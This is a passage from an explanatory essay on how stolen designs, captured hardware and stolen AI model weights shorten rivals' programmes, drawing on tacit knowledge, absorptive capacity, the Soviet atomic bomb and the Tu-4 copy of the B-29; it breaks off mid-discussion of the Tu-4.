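# Stolen weapons designs, tacit knowledge and stolen AI model weights

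## Tacit knowledge, absorptive capacity and what a thief can carry away

Technology theft is taking a rival's technical knowledge or equipment without consent, by spying, capture or hacking. Governments have long used it to shorten weapons programmes. The Soviet Union had stolen American documents when it built its first atomic bomb, and it had American B-29 bombers when it built the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29. Both projects still took Soviet engineers years. A newer target is the file that holds a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model, which a thief can run without rebuilding anything.

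How much work a theft saves depends on what the stolen thing contains and what the thief can already do. Sociologists and economists use "tacit knowledge" for the part of a skill that documents leave out, and "absorptive capacity" for the ability to use outside knowledge.

### Knowledge that documents leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that people know things they cannot tell, which he later phrased in his book *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was a cyclist, who knows how to ride but may have no idea how he keeps his balance. Polanyi's explanation was that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant about the things they rely on while attending to something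 else. The cyclist watches the road and relies on a stream of small corrections, so he describes those corrections poorly when asked.

Polanyi had a political reason to care about tacit knowledge. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi feared state control of science and believed a state could never possess knowledge this personal. State espionage is a fair test of that belief.

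The useful definitions for thinking about theft come from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007). Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored, copied and passed on without people meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put in that form. This covers both skills that may resist any description, such as a cyclist's balance, and simple facts that nobody has thought to write down. Carrigan gives an example of the second kind from Iran, whose engineers had plenty of information about building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many of the machines nevertheless went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that a trace of sweat was enough to wreck a centrifuge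 turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. Fabric gloves solved the problem, but by then the programme had lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan thinks, probably some weeks.

Measuring how much written designs leave out is hard, because people who build things also talk to one another. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines a case small enough to trace. The TEA laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The device was not large, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or it didn't. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed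 scientists at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including journal articles, preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or someone changing jobs. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a long period. After a visit, laboratories often built a laser that failed and went back with more questions. One group outside his sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

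The main reason was that the people with working lasers did not understand which features made them work. At one point, a laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which builders then thought insignificant, and a member of the Canadian laboratory spotted this only through long experience. Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

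Some of what the papers lacked was secret rather than tacit. Scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one said that published articles never contained enough for anyone else to do the work. A spy with full access to a laboratory's files would recover part of what its staff withhold, but not what they had failed to notice, which includes the point about the transformer. The study is also small, covering a single device in its first years, and Collins did not claim that building from paper was impossible. When he wrote, an American laboratory was attempting it from an unusually full article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though its first step had been to telephone the authors to check the tolerances.

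In a later case, Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Western laboratories did not repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later, and missing tacit knowledge explains at least part of the delay. Dennis similarly concludes that a nuclear weapons programme without the tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. The important question in a case of theft is therefore how much time and money the thief still had to spend.

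### When the skill moves into a machine

What counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. Dennis's example is PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", the one person there who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later standardised the procedure and built it into a machine, which laboratories can now buy and train their staff to operate without anyone having studied with the method's inventor.

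Equipment of this kind is a black box that lets its user do what once took a skilled person. Particle accelerators became black boxes too. In the 1930s a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early accelerator, generally needed someone who had worked with its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his group had published many papers. Today a company can buy an accelerator for industrial use.

These cases still require skill. Operators need some training, and the manufacturer needs engineers who understand how the product works. A laboratory can use a PCR machine to copy DNA without learning how to make one, let alone how to invent its replacement.

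### Absorptive capacity

Two thieves can steal the same thing and get very different amounts out of it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explained why for businesses in *Absorptive Capacity*, their term for a firm's ability to see the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Research and development (R&D) therefore produces new results and also gives the firm people who can understand the results of others. A firm cannot easily buy this ability when it needs it, because new staff take a long time to become useful in an unfamiliar organisation. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never catch up, because it can no longer tell which outside developments matter.

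Cohen and Levinthal set out the 1990 model in words and a diagram. The algebra comes from a paper they had published a year earlier, and Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restate it. With K for the knowledge a firm can actually use, it amounts to this:

K = x + β · γ(x, δ) · X

Here x is the firm's own R&D and X is the R&D of its rivals. The spillover rate β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rivals' R&D that leaks out. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the leaked knowledge that the firm can use. It rises with the firm's own R&D, x, and falls with the difficulty of the material, δ. The 1990 diagram adds knowledge from universities and government laboratories, which the firm also needs absorptive capacity to use.

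Suppose that rivals have done 100 units of research and half of it leaks, so 50 units are available to other firms. Suppose also that γ = x / (x + δ), a simple rule with the right general shape, where x is a firm's own research and the difficulty δ is 20. A firm with 30 units of its own research has a γ of 30/50, or 0.6, and gets 30 units from the leak. A firm with 1 unit has a γ of 1/21, or about 0.05, and gets about 2.4. If δ falls to zero, as if the rivals' knowledge had arrived as a machine that anyone could switch on, γ is 1 for both firms and each gets all 50 units. The firm with more research gains 20 units from the change, and the other gains almost 48.

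Cohen and Levinthal's original theory includes that limiting case. They noted that if outside knowledge took no expertise to use, a firm's own R&D would make no difference to how much it absorbed. They also expected an innovation built entirely into equipment to spread faster than one that requires expertise from its users. In their terms, a black box is knowledge with a δ close to zero, and it gives the most help to those with the least expertise.

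The evidence for the model is reasonable but indirect. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers. They reasoned that if learning takes research, firms should spend more on R&D where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to apply. Basic science fits that description better than applied science, which is closer to firms' needs. R&D spending did rise with the relevance of basic science to an industry, but not with the relevance of applied science. However, the study measured spending and did not observe learning directly. *R&D/Returns Causality* later questioned what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do a twentieth, and considered whether the statistics instead reflect some innate quality of firms. The puzzle is a good one, but it concerns leaders who learn from laggards.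 A thief is usually a laggard stealing from a leader, so it clearly has something to learn.

Other economists, among them Criscuolo and Narula in *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, have extended the argument from firms to countries. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that a country further behind the frontier has more to gain from each successful imitation, but in some models it also needs more skilled workers to succeed. They treat imitation, like research at the frontier, as an investment in its own right.

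### Model weights, and what else there is to steal

An AI model is a very large calculation. Model weights are the numbers in that calculation, and a leading model has billions of them or more. Together with the code that runs them, they produce the model's behaviour. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of data, scoring the results and adjusting the numbers slightly, over and over. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both use compute, meaning chips and the time spent on them. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A single answer needs very little compute by comparison, but answers for millions of users add up to a great deal. The finished weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and some developers publish theirs for download as open-weight models.

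The weights are explicit knowledge by MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, because they are symbols in a computer file. But they are an unusual kind, more like the PCR machine than a paper on PCR. No engineer wrote them, and an engineer can't learn from reading them how the developer chose its data or ran the training.

Weights are one of several things a thief might take, and for each the question is what the thief must still supply.

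| What the thief takes | What it provides | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as plans and test reports | Explicit knowledge of a design | Materials, factories, and the skill to turn the design into an object |
| Finished hardware | A working example | For a copy, the materials and production methods, which the thief must work out by taking the example apart (reverse engineering) |
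| A runnable file, such as model weights | Something that works as it stands | Computers to run it on, and people to keep it running |
| A model's outputs | Answers, possibly millions of them | A model of the thief's own to train on them, a technique called distillation |
| Research methods | Know-how for making better or cheaper models (algorithmic insights) | Compute, data, and researchers able to apply the methods |

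The right-hand column also depends on what the thief wants. A trained pilot can fly a captured bomber without knowing how its engines were cast. An air force that wants a thousand bombers has to find out, and one that wants a better bomber needs its own designers. A thief with a stolen model might likewise want to use it, use it at scale or build its successor. The file can be copied almost for free, so using it at scale requires chips, whereas the air force needed factories. A single theft can therefore have a difficulty δ near zero for one purpose and a high one for another.

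## Copying the atomic bomb from stolen documents

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb is probably the best-documented case of a state building a weapon from stolen papers. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, tested its first device in New Mexico in July 1945. Soviet spies had already delivered a detailed description of it, and Stalin's government ordered its scientists to make a copy. They tested the copy on 29 August 1949. The papers were accurate, the scientists were very good and Stalin had told them to spare no expense. The job still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed.

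One explanation is that the stolen documents left out skills the Soviet team had to develop for itself. Another is that a bomb needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which documents can't supply. Good evidence supports both explanations, but they are hard to separate.

### What the spies supplied and what the Americans published

The Soviet Union had built up what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity before there was anything to steal. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a strong physics community had grown up there in the 1920s and 1930s, much of it in Leningrad. Two of its members, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, spent 1939 to 1941 working out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction and estimating how much material a bomb would need. Khariton also directed an explosives laboratory from 1931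 to 1946, according to the Nuclear Museum, and bomb designers need to understand explosives as well as nuclear physics.

The Soviet government was slow to use what it stole. In October 1941 a secret British report reached Moscow, concluding that a bomb was possible within a few years. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected a trap. A year later Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom the government chose to lead a small nuclear project, read the report and judged that very good physicists had written it. But the project stayed small, and in May 1945, Holloway says, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 people.

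The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, as a member of a British mission. Fuchs worked on central parts of the plutonium bomb, which the United States tested in New Mexico and then dropped on Nagasaki. In June 1945, he gave a courier in Santa Fe his attempt at a comprehensive description of the bomb, with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). He also supplied facts about how plutonium behaves, which Soviet physicists could not measure because they had no plutonium. Others spied too, including Ted Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who was 19 when he volunteered. Moscow received the bomb's design from two separate spies, so it was less likely to be a trick. Historians who worked from notes on KGB files put the total stolen material at about 10,000 pages.

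Days after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the American government released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described in general terms how the Americans had produced their fissile material, but it left out the principle of the plutonium bomb and contained little about the chemistry and machining of plutonium, which Dennis counts among the project's real secrets. Fuchs's papers and the Smyth Report therefore complemented each other. Michael Gordin, in his history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, describes the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems to solve and a primer for the thousands of engineers whom the Soviet project drafted. A review of Gordin's book in the Jackson Free Press goes further and says that the reports the American government published openly were the greatest help the Soviet effort had.

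The bombings themselves revealed a more basic fact, that an atomic bomb could work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. MacKenzie compares this to a child who sees older brothers and sisters riding bicycles. Watching them doesn't teach the child to ride, but the child learns that early falls are no reason to give up. The Soviet leadership also knew that both uranium and plutonium bombs had succeeded. It built plants for both materials, as the Americans had, but it could pursue plutonium first without worrying that it was a dead end.

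### What Khariton's team had to redo

Khariton, who became head of bomb design, and a few trusted colleagues saw Fuchs's papers in the second half of 1945, when they were already working on their own design. Interviewed at 89 for Higgins's *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton recalled bitter arguments over whether to drop that design. The argument for copying the American design was that it had already passed a test. Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the most eminent Soviet physicist, objected in a November 1945 letter to Stalin that the American way was "very long and expensive", but he lost the argument. Khariton and his colleagues also preferred a proven design because they expected Beria to punish them if the first test failed.

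Much of the work that followed was repetition that had nothing to do with tacit knowledge, and a less suspicious government could have skipped some of it. Khariton told Higgins that the team had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, and that it redid every calculation to make sure the information was not a plant. Secrecy added to the work because Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists that spies had supplied some of the answers. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he instead proposed promising lines of research at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then investigated them independently. Holloway adds that this earned Kurchatov a great reputation for scientific intuition.

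According to MacKenzie, the nuclear experiments were difficult and dangerous, but manufacturing caused most of the trouble. The team had to make explosives of unusually consistent quality and electrical equipment of unusual precision, and its scientists had little experience of production. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the new weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. In 1948 General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, arrived as Khariton's deputy to take charge of the engineering, and another senior engineer took over the electrical work. The finished bomb was very close to the American one, though those involved thought it had minor differences.

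Fuchs's diagram could not directly help with any of this. It showed what the parts should be like, but the team still had to learn how to make them. Collins found the same gap between a published laser design and a working laser, but the bomb team faced it on the scale of an industry.

The fissile material took far more people. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. A Soviet mission to Germany, which included Khariton, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. Mines in the Soviet zone of Germany then became the main source. Problems later closed the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The official figures that Holloway cites in his Nuclear Museum interview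 show more than 600,000 people working on the project by 1951:

| Work | People, approximately |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | More than 100,000 |
| Construction | More than 200,000 |
| The weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar work | 100,000 |

Half of the Soviet project's workforce was finding or mining uranium. The weapons laboratory, where Fuchs's drawings were most useful, was only part of the smallest group. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the 1949 test, which shocked the Americans by coming so early, was two years behind the Soviet plan.

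Two years after testing the copy, the same laboratory tested a bomb of its own design, which Khariton said was much smaller than the American bomb and twice as powerful. The stolen design seems to have given his team certainty more than an ability they lacked.

### Britain, Livermore and Pakistan

A single case cannot show whether missing skill caused the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the fullest attempt at a comparison in a 1995 paper. They reasoned that if written knowledge were enough, any country with fissile material, a detailed diagram and instructions could easily build a basic bomb. If tacit knowledge mattered, each new programme would have to recreate it, which would take about as much effort as the first time, and a copy might well differ from the original.

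The Manhattan Project's physicists badly underestimated the job. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join Los Alamos, saying that making a bomb would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first staffing plan, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Gaps in knowledge of nuclear physics were part of the reason for this growth, but many of the hardest problems were practical ones in metallurgy, explosives and electronics.

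MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers described their work as an art, and said a newcomer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master it. They had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines, but thought it "pretty good" if a test came within 25% of the predicted explosive power. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but couldn't. Estimates of how many fully experienced designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

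Then they compared the programmes. These are their dates, with the gaps worked out:

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 1967 | 3 |

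No later country built an atomic bomb faster than the United States had, although all of them knew more at the start. Only the Soviet Union and Britain are known to have begun by copying the American design. China did not have a design to copy. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype bomb but broke the promise. When Soviet advisers withdrew in 1960, the two weapons designers among them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use.

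Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain could draw on more than twenty of its own scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. The United States ended the collaboration in 1946 and kept the written records, so the returning scientists helped compile a working manual from memory. Fuchs, whose spying had not yet been discovered, was the most helpful contributor. He remembered the work exceptionally well because he had spied on it, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers home.

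The British hoped that this would spare them most of the work done at Los Alamos. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Members of the mission had not seen every part of the American project, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. They solved some serious problems only in the last months before the test. They also changed the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

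Livermore is an even more direct test of what weapons designers can learn from documents. The United States founded it in September 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a nuclear weapon, and relations with the older laboratory were poor. Livermore's first two test devices, in March and April 1953, barely worked. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected power. Livermore had its first success in March 1955.

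However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first devices used a different nuclear material, in the hope of making smaller weapons, and a far more experienced team might also have failed with them. Livermore's failures are therefore good evidence that clever physicists need more than a library of documents to design weapons reliably, but poor evidence of how long the same people would have taken to copy a bomb that worked.

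American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a warhead tested successfully in 1966. Pakistani engineers reportedly still took several years to master an important part of it. One official compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Dennis adds press reports that China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and concludes that China's help did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. If these reports are right, Pakistan still had years of work to do with a proven design and material in hand. But Pakistan kept its programme secret, and much of the account rests on officials and news stories, so it deserves less weight than the British or Soviet records.

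### Missing skill or missing plutonium

Comparing the British and Soviet bomb programs seems to weaken the tacit knowledge argument. Britain took five years to build a bomb even though it had veterans of Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union took four with only papers. If contact with experienced people mattered most, Britain should have been faster.

The obvious explanation is that the Soviet programme had first call on the country's resources, while the British one had less to spend on fissile material and had to compete with other organisations for skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. They also say that the records do not separate designing a weapon from making the material for it, so nobody can tell from them how long the design work alone would take.

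A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let M be the number of years a country needs to produce enough fissile material for a bomb, and D the number it needs to design the rest and learn to make it. If the two efforts run side by side, the country can test its bomb after

T = max(M, D)

years, because the slower task sets the date. Suppose that the material takes four years. Documents that cut the design work from six years to three bring the test forward by two years, from six to four. If the design work would have taken only three years anyway, cutting it to one brings the test forward by nothing at all. Historians know T for each country, but usually not what M and D would have been separately.

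Plutonium may have been the bottleneck for the Soviet Union. The production reactor lost a year, and Khariton suggested to Higgins that plutonium was so short after the 1949 test that the country had no bombs until the next test in 1951. But the laboratory was still bringing in senior engineers in 1948, which suggests that the design work was unfinished too. Probably both plutonium production and design were running late. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their argument, gives both the massive effort to produce plutonium and the need to create engineering skills afresh as reasons for the four years. That is a sensible reading, though it leaves open how much each contributed.

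Livermore could draw on American stocks of fissile material, so M was close to zero, but it still took two and a half years to get a successful test. It would have been a nearly ideal test case if it had been trying to copy an existing bomb.

The success rate of first tests is more of a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi, as they admit. Outside the United States, every country's first nuclear test seems to have worked. If skill could pass only from person to person, the Soviet Union, France and China should have failed at first, as Livermore did. The reply is that their fissile material had cost so much that no programme would economise on the work that protected it. Los Alamos had reasoned the same way, and used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of experiments. This reply works, but it changes the claim to say that a programme can recreate the missing skill without a teacher,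 given enough time and staff.

Weapons designers may also not be neutral witnesses. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a good argument against a ban is that computer programs cannot replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves and answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to promote their programs. What the designers had worked on is probably a more serious limitation.

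They had spent their careers on compact, highly tuned weapons in which small errors matter a great deal. A country's first bomb is usually simpler and larger, and such bombs tolerate more error.

Hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, provide similar evidence. Three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first weapon than for later ones. The comparison slightly favors the followers. Doubts about whether early designs could work had slowed the Americans, and nobody had those doubts after 1952. The Soviet device of 1953 was also far weaker than the American one of 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon of the more powerful kind only in 1955. Even counting to 1955, however, the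 Soviet Union took six years to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the United States took seven.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also cannot rule out that the physicists may have lacked some ordinary written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. A physicist who has never cast metal will struggle whether or not the foundry's methods are in a book. If that was the problem, a bomb project could recruit metallurgists, as the Soviet project recruited production engineers, and would not need to get the skill from another country's bomb programme.

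The evidence best fits Dennis's conclusion that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. None of the cases supports a stronger claim, since the Soviet Union, France and China all built bombs without anyone who had designed one before. The delay matters mainly because it gives other governments time to respond.

### How much time the documents saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union run from almost nothing to about three years. Khariton told Higgins that it brought the test forward by "two or three years". Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which is also two or three years after the actual test in 1949. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's contribution. It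 also mentions that the CIA predicted in 1946, before Fuchs was exposed, that a Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953, one to four years after the actual test.

Gordin, the most sceptical, considers it an open question whether the stolen data saved any time at all, because the Soviet team checked and adapted it so laboriously, though he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. This seems too sceptical, since checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one, and avoiding a wrong turn saves the time it would have taken. But his doubt is reasonable if the test date depended on the plutonium supply, because time saved on design would then have done little to bring the test forward.

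The witnesses had reputations to protect. In the early 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov (1993) wrote *The Khariton version* to refute them. Khariton's statement that his team had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans was part of that dispute. He is more persuasive when he credits the spies with saving two or three years, because he didn't need to concede that much to defend his scientists. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service, also spoke against his own side's interest. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, he acknowledged the stolen information but insisted that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it. A book review published by the CIA calls the Soviet test the "direct result" of infiltrating the Manhattan Project, which is hard to reconcile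 with two years of Soviet theory before 1941 and 600,000 people at work by 1951.

Stolen documents can also be wrong. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study the subject. Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence. The other group, under the physicist Igor Tamm, did not, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, later scholars found that Fuchs's hydrogen bomb plans were totally misleading. The comparison is weak evidence, because there were only two groups and Sakharov was an exceptional physicist. Still, the design stolen in 1945 was valuable partly because the Americans were about to test it, while nobody had made the 1948 concept work.

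### A thief that already had the bomb

China's later espionage shows what stolen designs can offer a country that already has its own weapons, test results and designers. In 1999, a team from the CIA, other US agencies and the nuclear laboratories assessed the damage, and an independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the team's work (Carnegie Endowment, 1999).

By then China had been a nuclear power for 35 years. The *Intelligence Community Damage Assessment of China's Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Information* dates China's ambitious intelligence collection effort against the United States to at least the late 1970s. In the 1980s China realized that its missiles might not survive a first strike, which probably increased its interest in warheads small and light enough for mobile missiles. China therefore wanted help with a specific improvement, and its designers could judge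 what they received and fit it into their existing work.

The assessors concluded that the stolen information had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons, CBS News reported. They also found that China had learned valuable information openly, through conferences and scientific exchanges. Faster design work did not quickly produce a larger arsenal. That April, President Clinton, whose administration was under attack over the affair, said China had at best marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in the previous 15 years. The published findings include no estimate of how many years the stolen information saved. It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated this, because China's designers were also learning from conferences and their own laboratories.

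## Copying captured hardware: the Tu-4 bomber and the K-13 missile

In the second half of 1945, while Khariton's group was reading Fuchs's papers, another Soviet team was taking apart a Boeing B-29 Superfortress, the type of aircraft that had dropped the plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, and the Soviet Union had three that could fly. Soviet engineers knew that the design worked and could measure every part, but they still had to find out what the parts were made of and how to manufacture them. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and reached the air force in quantity about two years later.

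In the late 1950s, Soviet engineers copied a much simpler American weapon, the Sidewinder missile, and had the copy in production about 15 months after their government ordered it.

### From Vladivostok to Moscow

The Soviet government asked for American heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, the US programme for supplying wartime allies, and Washington refused each time. Soviet intelligence already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29, according to *Made in the U.S.S.R*, an article by the historian Von Hardesty in Smithsonian magazine. *Tu-4 BULL*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, reports a defector's later claim that Soviet intelligence also had partial blueprints by 1943. But Stalin ordered a copy only after he had complete aircraft.

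The first B-29, Ramp Tramp, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok on 29 July 1944 after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. Two more landed that November, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so it kept the bombers and interned the crews, whom it later smuggled out through Iran.

Flying a captured B-29 was fairly easy. The Soviet navy gave the job to Semyon Reidel, a pilot and engineer who knew English and had ferried many American aircraft to the front. His team used a dictionary to work through the manuals found on board and relabelled every switch. After a few weeks of study, Reidel took off on 9 January 1945, and two other pilots were soon taking turns at the controls. Ramp Tramp, one of the captured B-29s, stayed in use for nearly a decade. But three B-29s were too few to make a bomber force, and in the spring of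 1945 the Soviet Union had perhaps 32 other four-engined bombers fit to fly, all of an outdated and unreliable type.

Andrei Tupolev, whose bureau had built the world's largest passenger plane in the 1930s, was already working on a long-range bomber of his own, the "64". FAS says the design existed by August 1944, with a planned range of 6,500 kilometres carrying four tonnes of bombs, but Smithsonian magazine dates the start of the project to January 1945. The bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), by Walter Boyne, a former director of the US National Air and Space Museum.

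In June 1945 Stalin cancelled Tupolev's own bomber, the 64, and gave him two years to produce an exact copy of the B-29. Tupolev thought this foolish because he expected the 64 to fly further and carry more. But Stalin had imprisoned him in the late 1930s, and he was in no position to refuse. Insisting on an exact copy made good engineering sense, because changing one part can force changes to others. A heavier pump, for example, may need a stronger bracket, which changes the load on the frame behind it, and each change gives another factory something to redesign.

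### Dismantling the bomber

On the night of 10 July 1945, Tupolev first inspected the B-29 he had chosen for dismantling. It stood at Moscow's Central Airfield, in the only hangar there that could hold it. A second B-29 stayed on the ground as a reference, and Ramp Tramp kept flying to supply test data and train crews.

The team took the aircraft apart in the reverse order of Boeing's assembly process, first into sections and then into parts. They numbered, weighed, measured and photographed each part and wrote a description of it. Specialists analysed what it was made of, and a design team was assigned to reproduce it.

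This produced 40,000 detailed drawings of 105,000 parts, according to Smithsonian magazine and CBS News, both relying on Hardesty's research. One drawing can cover several parts. Accounts that give 105,000 as the number of drawings seem to confuse the two figures. A thousand draftsmen made the drawings, and the design work took about a year.

More than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations then had to make the parts. Tupolev arranged for each ministry to appoint a senior official, often a deputy minister, to answer to Beria for late or poor work. His staff tracked every part on order with a set of four cards and displayed the finished parts across two floors of the design bureau, each with the name of the manager responsible. People worked up to 14 hours a day and, in some periods, had only one day off a month.

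Much of this story comes from Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked with Tupolev and wrote an unofficial biography of him. Kerber is a valuable witness. He is probably generous to his old boss, but the scale of the effort does not depend on his opinion of Tupolev.

### What the engineers could not measure

Engineers with a finished aircraft can measure its wings, trace its wiring and see which systems its designers thought necessary. They can use chemical analysis to find out what a metal part contains, although Soviet laboratories had a lot of trouble with the B-29's plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. To reproduce an alloy, they need more than its ingredients, because its strength also depends on how the factory heats, cools and rolls it. Soviet plants had to alter their standard techniques to get suitable materials.

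Tolerances, the amounts by which a part may differ from its drawing, are harder still to recover. A hole that measures 10.02 millimetres across may come from a design that allowed 10.00 to 10.05, or it may be a mistake that an inspector missed. Comparing the same hole in three aircraft and a wreck helps a little, but four examples are too few to establish the permitted range. A factory that guesses too wide a range will make parts that don't fit, and one that guesses too narrow a range will waste time, as one laboratory in Collins's laser study did with its electrodes.

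The team could measure a dimension perfectly and still be unable to reproduce it. Much of the B-29's aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills, which worked in metric sizes, could not roll sheet to that thickness. Rounding to a metric size meant trading weight against stiffness, because the weight of a flat panel rises in proportion to its thickness, t, while its stiffness against bending rises with t³. If an engineer could choose between sheets of 1.5 and 1.8 millimetres, the thinner sheet would make the panel about 6% lighter but 16% less stiff, while the thicker one would make it 46% stiffer but 13% heavier. A bomber whose skin was 13% heavier throughout would lose range or bomb load.

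Tupolev's engineers therefore had to work out what loads each panel needed to withstand. They used sheet from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres thick, which made some areas stronger than the original, and the aircraft was only about 1% heavier than a B-29. This required people who could redo some of Boeing's structural calculations, not just trace its parts.

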